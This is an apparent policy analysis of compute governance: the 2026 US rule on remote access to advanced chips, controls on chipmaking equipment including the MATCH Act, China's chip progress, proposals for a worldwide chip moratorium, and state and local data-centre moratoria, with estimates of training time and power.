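The rule now in force is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment afterwards. The bureau credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. The text uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where others would write "AI", because an executive order prescribes the term. The rule covers the same kinds of chips as before and does not concern a future superhuman system.

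One part adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which exporters need a licence. The bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Exporters do not need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, provided they report the shipments. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

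The exception lets Amazon, Microsoft and Google keep expanding in the five countries while their local competitors wait for licences. Analysts cited in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) believe that some corporate customers may turn to the American companies for more certain access to the latest chips. A Thai industry source also cited there expects the American companies to face the least disruption, and says that operators could delay or revise Thai projects that depend on Chinese tenants. The source may well represent the local competitors, but the American companies' advantage follows directly from the rule. One argument for the exception is that American officials can inspect and punish American companies more easily.

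The larger change concerns remote access. The bureau decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia. The bureau's 2024 corrections to its rules did not address this gap, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*.

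Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The rental itself still does not count as an export. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking.

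Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes several provisions against obvious ways round this:

- The operator has to add up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and copy data between them as one system.
- If a data centre takes on Chinese customers after its chips have arrived, and passes the limit, whoever makes that change needs a licence.
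- Foreign-made servers are not exempt because American parts make up only a small share of their value, as many foreign products are under other US export rules.

Officials decide on applications case by case. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't may face restrictions on future exports, which could seriously harm a business that has to keep buying new chips. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shopping sites and social media show their users, are exempt because the bureau does not think they pose the same threat. The limit is applied through exports, so it does not cover a data centre in Virginia whose chips have never left the country.

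The new rule also makes it harder for some foreign chip designers to get advanced chips from fabs and packaging companies abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires these manufacturers to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless the evidence shows otherwise. The new rule leaves designers from countries that need a licence fewer ways to overcome that presumption. It also repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

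### What 12,000,000 TPP allows

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At 40% utilisation:

760 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then take about 3.3 million seconds, or 39 days. The same cluster would need much longer for the largest models:

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 760 H100s |
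|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | under 10²³ | under 4 days |
| A run of 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 39 days |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | about 2 years |
| A run of 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | about 10½ years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 53 years |

Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve these times, because an H100 handles them twice as fast, but would not change the result. Without a licence, a Chinese company can't rent enough chips in one foreign data centre to train a leading general model before it is out of date. But it can train a dangerous specialised model as small as AlphaFold 2 in less than a week, and it can also train a respectable general model. DeepSeek reported that V3 took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time, which 760 H800s would provide in five months.

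The limit also allows a good deal of inference. A model with a terabyte of weights fits on two servers of eight H100s each, so 760 chips could run 47 copies, each serving many users at once. A company that needs more could rent from several unconnected data centres, up to the limit in each. Inference and small experiments are easy to split between sites, but a single large training run is harder to split because its chips have to exchange results all the time. Connecting the sites for that purpose might make them "linked". A company that managed to combine ten such sites could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in just over a year.

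The rule leaves unclear whether an operator with a hundred small Chinese tenants must add their use together, because its introduction refers to computing power for "companies" in one place and for "an entity" in another. Morrison Foerster advise companies to comment on both the threshold and how use is added up. The threshold will also need revising. If the compute required for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, 760 H100s will be able to do in 39 days in late 2028 what would now take them almost a year.

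### Chip, country, customer or use

American rules now combine four kinds of limit, and each makes up for some weakness in the others.

A limit on the performance of each chip is the easiest to check. An exporter can read the TPP off a specification sheet, and a laboratory can test it, without knowing anything about the buyer. But designers can build chips to stay within a published limit, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H20. A fixed threshold, such as a TPP of 4,800, also covers more ordinary products as they get faster, and some high-end gaming chips already exceed it. A government that wants to keep a rival behind can raise the threshold as its own chips improve, which is roughly what the H200 policy did. A government worried about what anyone could do with a given amount of compute cannot raise it in this way, and may even have to lower it as training methods improve.

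Customs officers can enforce limits by country because they can see where a shipment is going. But chips can be resold or rented out from a country that is not on the list, and adding that country restricts everyone in it. Thai hospitals and universities that want to buy advanced chips now face the same licence requirement as a company fronting for a Chinese buyer. Since buyers can move on to another unlisted country, the bureau has also threatened import restrictions and stricter licensing for countries whose governments tolerate evasion.

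Limits by customer avoid some of this harm because they apply to a company wherever it operates, without restricting others nearby. But they depend on the seller knowing who owns each customer and who ends up using the chips. A Thai data centre might rent a cluster to a local firm that rents it on to a Chinese one. The Nation Thailand reports that operators expect to have to check ownership, hire staff and lose some business. Large cloud companies can absorb those costs more easily than small ones. A test based on where a company has its headquarters also treats every Chinese company alike, whether or not it works for the army.

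Limits by use come closest to the concern, which is what people do with the chips. The exemption for recommender systems spares a large and mostly harmless business, but a cluster that recommends videos could later train a language model, and the operator may not be able to tell the difference. Even apparently simple categories can be unclear. The 2023 rule treats chips "designed or marketed" for data centres more strictly than others, and Akin Gump point out that the 2024 corrections did not explain the phrase further.

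A government that wants to slow AI everywhere has fewer options, because its policy doesn't single out any country or customer. It has to limit the chips themselves, the total quantity anyone may hold, and how they are used, including through training thresholds. The American rules provide a tested way to measure a chip and a first attempt at adding up computing power across data centres. They provide much less help with limits on use, because the bureau has mostly been able to ask who the customer is instead of what the chips are computing.

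## Restricting the factories and machines that make chips

A ban on selling chips to a country works only until that country can make enough of its own. To do that, it needs machines, memory and software from a small group of companies, nearly all of them in the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea. Controls on these supplies affect every advanced chip the country might otherwise make, including future designs.

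### What a chipmaker cannot easily replace

Lithography determines how fine a chip's pattern can be. The closest spacing of lines that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

smallest spacing = 2 × k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics take in. The factor k depends on the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion machines, use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and reach an aperture of 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the silicon. EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light and, in the common version, have an aperture of 0.33.

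DUV: 2 × 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 71 nanometres

EUV: 2 × 0.25 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 20 nanometres

A fab without EUV can make finer lines by splitting one pattern between several rounds of exposure and etching, which is called multi-patterning. Each round takes machine time, has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres, and can introduce defects. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip and found that Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, now spaces its finest metal wires 32.5 nanometres apart. Halving the finest spacing that DUV can print in one exposure only gets down to about 36 nanometres, so SMIC has to divide the pattern further.

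| Input | What it does | Main suppliers | How hard it is for China to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Prints the finest patterns in one exposure | ASML | Very hard: a Chinese prototype had made no working chips by late 2025 |
| Immersion DUV lithography | Prints coarser patterns, or fine ones in several rounds | ASML, Nikon | Hard: SMIC was testing a Chinese machine in 2025 |
| Etching tools | Cut the printed pattern into the material below | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | Partly done: Chinese firms sell tools for many steps |
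| Deposition tools | Add films, some only a few atoms thick | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International | Partly done, with gaps in the most precise steps |
| High-bandwidth memory | Feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Hard: Chinese production is recent and small |
| Design software | Turns a circuit description into a layout and checks it | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Partly done for older processes |
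| Parts and servicing | Keep installed machines accurate | The makers of each machine | Hard for lithography, easier for simpler tools |

The United States added high-bandwidth memory to its controls in December 2024. The controls covered memory stacks with a bandwidth above two gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which included every stack then in production. But they applied to memory sold separately, while a stack packaged with a permitted processor came under the limits for processors. China could therefore still import high-bandwidth memory inside Nvidia's H20 processors.

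Chip design software has proved harder to use as leverage. In May 2025 the US government told the three main suppliers that they needed licences to sell to China, then withdrew the demand in July as part of a trade deal. Chinese designers could keep using the copies they had, although they would need updates to move to a new manufacturing process.

Restrictions on servicing affect machines that China already owns. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that more than 300 DUV machines are running in Chinese fabs. A ban on new sales would leave them all working, but a ban on spare parts, software updates and maintenance would gradually reduce what they can produce, unless Chinese engineers learned to maintain them. Critics cited by IO+ think the engineers might take the machines apart, modify them and copy them. A government can probably use a servicing ban only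 once, because a customer that has lost its service contract will try never to depend on one again.

### How the Netherlands and Japan joined

American companies lead in many etching, deposition and inspection tools, but lithography machines come from the Netherlands and Japan. Under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019. In October 2022, new American rules restricted equipment for Chinese fabs that make advanced processors and memory, and barred American citizens and residents from supporting those fabs without a licence. American toolmakers had to withdraw staff from China, while foreign competitors could keep theirs there.

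In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed with the United States to introduce their own controls, but the three governments did not publish the terms. That July Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment, used in steps such as cleaning, deposition, lithography and etching. Its rules did not name China. Since September 2023 ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export its newer immersion machines, and a year later the Dutch government extended the requirement to two older models.

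The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 is the looser successor to the Cold War committee that agreed the West's common export-control lists. It works by consensus and Russia is a member, so the United States, the Netherlands and Japan coordinated their controls on chipmaking machines outside it. Their rules still differ. Dutch and Japanese controls mostly list machines, while the American ones also list Chinese companies and restrict what Americans may do for them. Reuters' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025) reports that an investigation by the House of Representatives' China committee found that these differences let foreign toolmakers sell to some Chinese firms that American toolmakers could not. Chinese buyers spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers in 2024. According to the news site PYMNTS, that was 66% more than in 2022 and nearly 39%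 of those companies' sales.

ASML sold most of that year's immersion machines to China, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. The United States shares some of the blame. According to the same report, it put SMIC on its list of restricted companies in 2020 but kept granting licences for sales to it.

Much of this equipment went to fabs making older types of chips, which the controls were not meant to restrict. But a company can buy a machine for an old fab and move it to an advanced one. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, this is why some members of Congress now want to restrict whole companies instead of individual fabs.

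### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act reached both houses of Congress in April 2026. It would require the Commerce Department to identify "chokepoint" equipment that China cannot make, such as immersion DUV machines, and ban its sale or servicing anywhere in China. It would also cut off all fabs run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that lawmakers have since dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut at very low temperatures.

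Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. After that, the United States would apply its own controls to foreign machines that contain or depend on American technology. In June, Baumgartner (2026) proposed a version for the annual defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which would allow 240 days, with one possible extension of 60, and would expire after five years. The ban on chokepoint equipment would exempt existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and run. The text also lists components to consider for control, including light sources, optics and lasers, so that Chinese toolmakers could not build their own machines from Western parts. Any such deadline gives Chinese fabs several months to stockpile, a risk Baumgartner acknowledges in the amendment.

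The Dutch government calls US measures that reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The Dutch parliament has written to Congress, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten is seeking European support (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Under new Chinese decrees, foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions could face heavy penalties, so ASML might be unable to comply with both American and Chinese law.

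ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales to China would only make Chinese rivals develop their own machines faster. ASML could lose up to $9 billion of sales, and China accounts for about a fifth of its revenue this year. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, replies that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push ASML out of the market anyway.

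Continued sales will not end China's effort to become independent in chips, which predates the controls. But Chinese fabs bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, which suggests that they still prefer foreign equipment when they can get it. Chinese toolmakers improve faster when fabs have to buy from them. A ban on sales would therefore reduce China's chip output over the next few years and probably end its need for ASML sooner. That trade is reasonable if a government expects the next few years of AI to be decisive, but poor if it is planning a worldwide limit in the 2030s.

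Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the defence package on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). But Senator Ruben Gallego considers the MATCH Act too broad as written and has said it may be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

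### How far China has got

SMIC's best process, which it calls N+3, is the third generation of a "7-nanometre" class. These names label generations and do not measure any part of the chip. Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3 packs transistors as densely as TSMC's N6 process, but is more complex, less efficient and harder to control. TSMC brought N6 into production in 2020, and Huawei released the phone chip they examined, the Kirin 9030, in late 2025, so SMIC is about five years behind on density. SMIC's wires are about 10% closer together than those in Intel's latest laptop processors, but Ahmad and Wagner call this a cherry-picked comparison. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* places the process well short of the 5-nanometre generation at TSMC and Samsung. SMIC also still lags in energy efficiency, according to *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026).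 Lower efficiency makes a large data centre more expensive to run.

Yield, the share of finished chips that work, is less certain because SMIC does not publish it. An analyst at TechInsights expects "significant yield challenges" for N+3, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. For Huawei's AI chips, made on an earlier process, the Financial Times reported a yield of close to 40% in February 2025, double that of a year before. Larger chips suffer more, because a single defect can ruin the whole chip. In the simplest model:

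yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × area in square centimetres)

If a production line has a yield of 40% for a large AI processor, its yield for a phone chip one fifth the size is 0.4^(1/5), or about 83%. SMIC's success with a phone chip is therefore only weak evidence that it can make AI processors cheaply.

Estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of four. Kessler, of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. Part of the difference is that SemiAnalysis included processors that TSMC had made earlier and that reached Huawei through a front company. These processors increase the number of chips Huawei could assemble, but not the number China could manufacture.

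SMIC's limited capacity also holds back the rest of the industry. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, report that fifteen Chinese AI chip designers are competing for its 7-nanometre-class production. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, attributes the unexpectedly strong demand to power, specialty memory and controller chips. These are used in AI equipment but are much easier to make than AI processors.

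Huawei plans to make up for its lack of EUV machines by stacking layers of 7-nanometre-class silicon. *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* describes a target of 295 million transistors per square millimetre, which would match the density of a future TSMC process. Stacking would make each chip more powerful, but every extra layer uses fab capacity that could have produced another chip, so it does little to relieve the chip shortage.

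Memory may be an even tighter limit. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that CXMT could make about two million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026, enough for about 250,000 of Huawei's 910C processors, which use eight each. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-owned Global Times, reports that CXMT began mass production of a new generation of memory in September 2026, but the products CXMT announced were for phones and similar devices. The article also puts Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 960DT, in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, but does not give the number Huawei expects to make.

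China is furthest behind in making its own lithography machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. High-volume production would take longer.

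### Stopping chip production everywhere

A government that wants to slow everyone could use the same bottlenecks to stop the supply of chips at its source. Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium under which all countries would stop making new AI chips. The relevant fabs number only in the dozens and are huge and fragile, and rival states could check satellite images and electricity use to confirm that they had shut down. Nobody would need to inspect what data centres are running. Barnett and colleagues think one country might impose the moratorium alone as a last resort, but they expect that possibility to be most useful for bringing rivals to an agreement.

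Krueger (2026), in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, proposes removing the existing chips as well. Governments would close the most advanced fabs, shut down much of the work of the companies that supply them, and compensate the owners. They would also buy back chips, perhaps paying well above the market price for unrecorded ones. Krueger's main argument is that this would protect liberty. If dangerous AI gets cheaper every year and the hardware stays in circulation, governments will be tempted to monitor what everyone does with it. They would have less reason to do so if few AI chips remained. Some former chip engineers might still have to accept monitoring to ensure they had not secretly resumed their work.

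**Chips already sold.** A moratorium on its own would leave these in use, and there are already enough of them for very large training runs. Suppose a developer gathered two million H100-equivalents, a tenth of those sold by the end of 2025, and trained a model on them for six months at 35% utilisation:

(2 × 10⁶) × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × (1.6 × 10⁷) × 0.35 ≈ 10²⁸ FLOP

This is about 20 times the compute used for Grok 4, and it requires no new chips. In mid-2025 Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that AI compute would grow a hundredfold by 2030. AI compute has already grown four- to sixfold since then, at the rates Epoch AI has measured. A moratorium could still prevent most of the expected growth, but it would not stop the next few generations of models.

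A buyback would address this directly, but at great expense. At an assumed price of $20,000 per H100-equivalent, the chips sold by the end of 2025 would cost governments $400 billion, before any premium or payment to the companies. Governments would also have to find the chips, and Barnett considers new production much easier to track than hardware already sold and distributed. Five companies hold most AI compute, so a buyback could quickly reach most of the stock, but the chips it missed would tend to belong to owners who want to conceal what they are doing.

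**Other uses of fabs.** TSMC's advanced fabs also make processors for phones, laptops and ordinary servers. Krueger expects that consumers would lose little if hardware went back a decade, since phones and laptops have not improved much recently. That may be true of their speed, but people would still need replacements, and older fabs lack the spare capacity to make all the chips for them. Krueger leaves open whether TSMC would close completely.

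Letting fabs run but forbidding them to make AI chips would give up much of the moratorium's appeal, because compliance would be harder to verify. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for verifiably shutting down a fab as ready. They rate surveillance and inspections inside working fabs one grade lower. These could check that a fab makes only authorised designs. Phone processors and AI processors cannot be distinguished by satellite, so inspectors would have to go into the fabs and see designs that companies guard closely.

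Governments might do better to target manufacturing steps that AI chips need but phone chips do not. They could stop the stacking of high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins it to large processors, while letting fabs keep running. Designers could respond with AI chips that use ordinary memory, which would be slower for most AI work but still usable. A moratorium that covered only EUV fabs would leave the Chinese industry running, because SMIC makes AI chips without EUV. One that covered every fab able to make 7-nanometre-class chips with DUV machines would include many more sites.

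Supporters of dismantling chip factories need rebuilding to be slow, ideally taking a decade or more. Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature, and China's experience also suggests that rebuilding would be slow. Seven years after losing access to EUV machines, China has none in production, despite state funding, hundreds of foreign DUV machines and engineers trained at ASML.

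But China has been trying to develop a technology it never had. The countries that closed their fabs would still have the designs, the records and, for some years, the people. TSMC took between four and five years to get from announcing its first advanced fab in Arizona, in May 2020, to starting production there in late 2024, and all its suppliers were in business. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington research centre CNAS, also says that adding capacity takes years, not decades. Restarting an idle fab with its machines intact would take less time than building a new one.

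A decade is therefore plausible only if governments also dismantle ASML and its main suppliers, and the teams that know how to build EUV machines break up. Even then, the governments would have to deal with the DUV machines, since SMIC has shown that these are enough to make AI chips.

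## Restricting data centres and electricity

AI chips need a building with power and cooling. The authorities that can refuse these are mostly local or regional. Few of them are responsible for AI, but they can still hold up a lot of construction. The law firm Perkins Coie (2026) describes local resistance that has blocked or delayed billions of dollars' worth of projects across the United States.

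### Who can refuse a data centre

| Lever | What it does | Who usually holds it in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Planning permission | Decides whether anyone can build on a site | Cities, towns and counties |
| Grid connection | Decides when a site gets power, and how much | Utilities and regional grid operators, under state and federal regulators |
| Generation permits | Limit the turbines and diesel generators a site may run | State or local air-quality agencies, applying federal law |
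| Water rules | Limit what a site may take for cooling | Local water suppliers and state agencies |
| Tariffs for large users | Make a site pay for new power plants and lines, or for power it reserves but does not use | State utility commissions |
| Moratorium | Suspends one or more of the approvals above | Whoever grants the approval, or a legislature above them |

Some of these measures barely slow a rich developer. A data centre that cannot get water can use a cooling system that needs very little water but more electricity. Higher electricity prices would also do little. An H100 chip running all year uses about 12,000 kilowatt-hours, including its share of the server and cooling. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $1,000, compared with perhaps $20,000 for the chip, so a company short of compute would pay double for the power.

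Electricity tariffs discourage weaker projects. In July 2025 Ohio's regulators made large new data centres pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. Requests to the utility AEP Ohio then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Developers often apply in several places for a single project, so much of the drop was probably in requests for data centres that would never have been built.

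Cutting off power to a working site would take effect much faster. A Texas law of June 2025 requires large new users to let the grid operator disconnect them when the grid is about to fail. Lawmakers wrote it to prevent blackouts, and it does not authorise anyone to stop a training run for safety reasons. Backup generators would keep many sites running for a while after a disconnection. A 635-megawatt data centre proposed near Massena, New York, would have 316 diesel generators, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud More Moratoriums on Data Centers* (2026). To stop such a site, a government would have to cut off its fuel too, or order the operator to shut down.

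### What a megawatt buys

Most proposed limits on data centres are in megawatts. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 with its server and cooling, and 40% utilisation, 100 megawatts is enough for a very large training run:

100 megawatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 71,000 chips

71,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

10²⁶ ÷ (2.8 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days

Newer chips do more computation with the same power. The table shows the same calculation for the H100's predecessor and for the B200, with similar allowances for servers and cooling.

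| Chip | Introduced | Power per chip (kW) | Chips on 100 MW | Days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 0.9 | 111,000 | 84 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1.4 | 71,000 | 41 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.0 | 50,000 | 26 |

A megawatt of B200s does more than three times as much computation as a megawatt of A100s, an improvement of about a third each year. A limit fixed in megawatts loosens at that rate even if training methods don't improve. To hold compute constant, a regulator would have to lower the limit every year or count the chips instead.

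The thresholds in recent American proposals are high for this purpose. A site just under 50 megawatts, the limit in New York, could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 51 days with B200s. At 20 megawatts, the other common limit, a site could repeat GPT-4's training run in 26 days. The thresholds also cover large data centres that have little to do with AI, such as ones for storing files or processing payments, because a power meter does not show what the electricity is used for.

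Power is still useful as a rough check on a country's total computing power. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres' electricity use would rise from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, to 945 in 2030. If AI used the whole increase, equivalent to a constant 60 gigawatts, it could run 43 million H100s, or 30 million B200s with the computing power of 69 million H100s. Because the same electricity supplies over 50% more computing power with B200s, forecasts of electricity use don't predict computing power well.

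Forecasts for single regions are even less reliable, because they often start from developers' requests. New York's grid operator had requests for nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres in May 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). If all these data centres were built and filled with Nvidia B200 chips, they would hold about two-thirds as much computing power as all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Developers will probably build only a fraction of them.

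### Singapore and Dublin

Singapore's government, which owns most of the country's land, stopped releasing land for data centres in 2019. It also stopped companies from building them on state land they already held. By 2020, data centres used about 7% of the country's electricity. The government ended the pause in January 2022 and began to ration new capacity, favouring efficient designs. In July 2023 it chose four proposals totalling about 80 megawatts, and in 2024 it promised at least 300 megawatts more.

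Ireland restricted data centres through the electricity grid. In November 2021 the energy regulator told the grid operator, EirGrid, to consider whether a data centre was in an area short of power, and whether it could generate its own or reduce its use when supplies ran low. EirGrid then indicated that new data centres around Dublin were unlikely to get connections before 2028. But data centres with existing contracts could keep adding servers, and the sector's share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 18% in 2022 to 22% in 2024. In December 2025 the regulator introduced a policy that lets data centres connect if they provide enough generation or storage to match their demand.

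### What American governments have passed

| Measure | Content | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maine's LD 307 | Pause on data centres above 20 MW until November 2027 | Failed: the governor vetoed it on 24 April |
| New York's Executive Order 62 | Pause on state environmental permits for data centres of 50 MW or more | In force since 14 July, with no fixed end |
| New York's Responsible Data Center Development Act | One-year pause on state permits from 20 MW | Passed on 4 June, but not signed |
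| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act | National halt to building and upgrading | Not law, and lapses when this Congress ends in January |
| Local ballot measures of 3 November | Bans, pauses, zoning and other rules | Voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 |

Maine came close to being the first state with a data-centre moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. She said she would have signed it if it had exempted a project at a former paper mill. The House then voted 72–65 to override the veto, well short of the two-thirds required (Budion 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*). By 8 June, twelve states besides Maine and New York had moratorium bills, none of which had moved past introduction, according to the Rockefeller Institute's list. Their thresholds ranged from 1 megawatt in Virginia to 100 megawatts in Oklahoma and three other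 states, and some bills had no threshold.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused some data centre permits by executive order while the legislature's stricter bill was still pending. Her order stops the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits until officials have studied the industry's effects, which she expects to take about a year. It exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medicine, education or certain research, as well as projects whose applications the agency considered complete by 14 July. It does not affect local permits. The headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted development at $10 billion. President Trump demanded that Hochul reverse the order, and she refused within hours, according to *Trump calls New York's data centre pause a 'terrible decision'*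 (Stan, 2026). *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the legislature's bill was still on its way to her desk on 2 December.

Cities and counties have done more than the states. The National League of Cities found that at least 76 local governments had tried to adopt a moratorium or ban, most of them successfully (Route Fifty, *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds*, 2026). The true number is probably much higher, since The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* had already put it above 300. Most are pauses while officials write standards (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026), and many are short. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year ban in August 2025, and Lysander, New York, adopted a six-month one in May 2026 when it faced a proposal for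 a 300-megawatt site. A developer that expects to wait years for a grid connection may lose little from a six-month pause.

The November ballots included some longer-lasting restrictions. Voters approved five complete bans and twelve partial ones (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*), and voters in Wilmington, Ohio, refused to rezone four areas of residential land. Three more local votes were due in December. Developers have started to challenge local bans in court, arguing that officials exceeded their authority or denied them due process and equal protection (Tom's Hardware, *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*).

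### Whose problem a moratorium solves

Most of these measures would be much the same if data centres were not used for AI. Residents complain about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of land, and States Newsroom's *More cities are pressing pause on data centers as local backlash grows* (2026) gives electricity prices and environmental harm as the main concerns behind recent local decisions. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia wants a statewide moratorium that exempts projects if they do not raise bills, pollute or depend on secret deals. These conditions would not limit what AI models a developer could train.

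Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March. The bill is meant to slow AI development so that democratic government has time to respond, according to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would halt data centre construction until Congress passes laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, protect workers from displacement and share the industry's wealth. New data centres would also have to avoid raising utility bills or harming the environment, and affected communities could reject them. The moratorium could last indefinitely, because Congress would have to end it expressly.

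The bill's definition suits AI better than a plain limit in megawatts. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", whatever its power, and any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. Two servers with eight H100s each use about 20 kilowatts together. The halt also covers upgrades, so operators probably could not replace old chips with more efficient ones. This would keep a limit on buildings from loosening as chips improve. But the bill defines neither "upgrading" nor "at scale", and existing data centres could still be used to train models.

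In November Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, also called for a moratorium. He and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already proposed that data centres supply their own power so that households do not pay for it. This would also make data centres independent of the grid, so a government that wanted to slow AI would find it harder to restrict them by limiting their grid power.

Many politicians want the industry to keep building data centres but pay the costs itself. By July, twenty-three governors had reportedly signed a White House pledge to protect households from those costs (Rowe, 2026, *WATCH LIVE*). Senate Democrats blocked Senator Jon Husted's bill to make technology companies pay for the generation and infrastructure their data centres need. The Democrat who blocked a House-passed bill on these costs in September argued that it did not go far enough (CBS News, *Senate Democrat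 blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*). State legislatures, however, have become less welcoming to data centres. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that about 11% of recent data centre bills offered new or larger incentives, compared with 32% in the previous set.

### Where the building goes instead

Critics of moratoria argue that developers will build elsewhere. S&P Global quotes a warning that broad moratoria push projects towards places with more predictable rules. This is an opinion, and most of the American pauses are too recent to test it.

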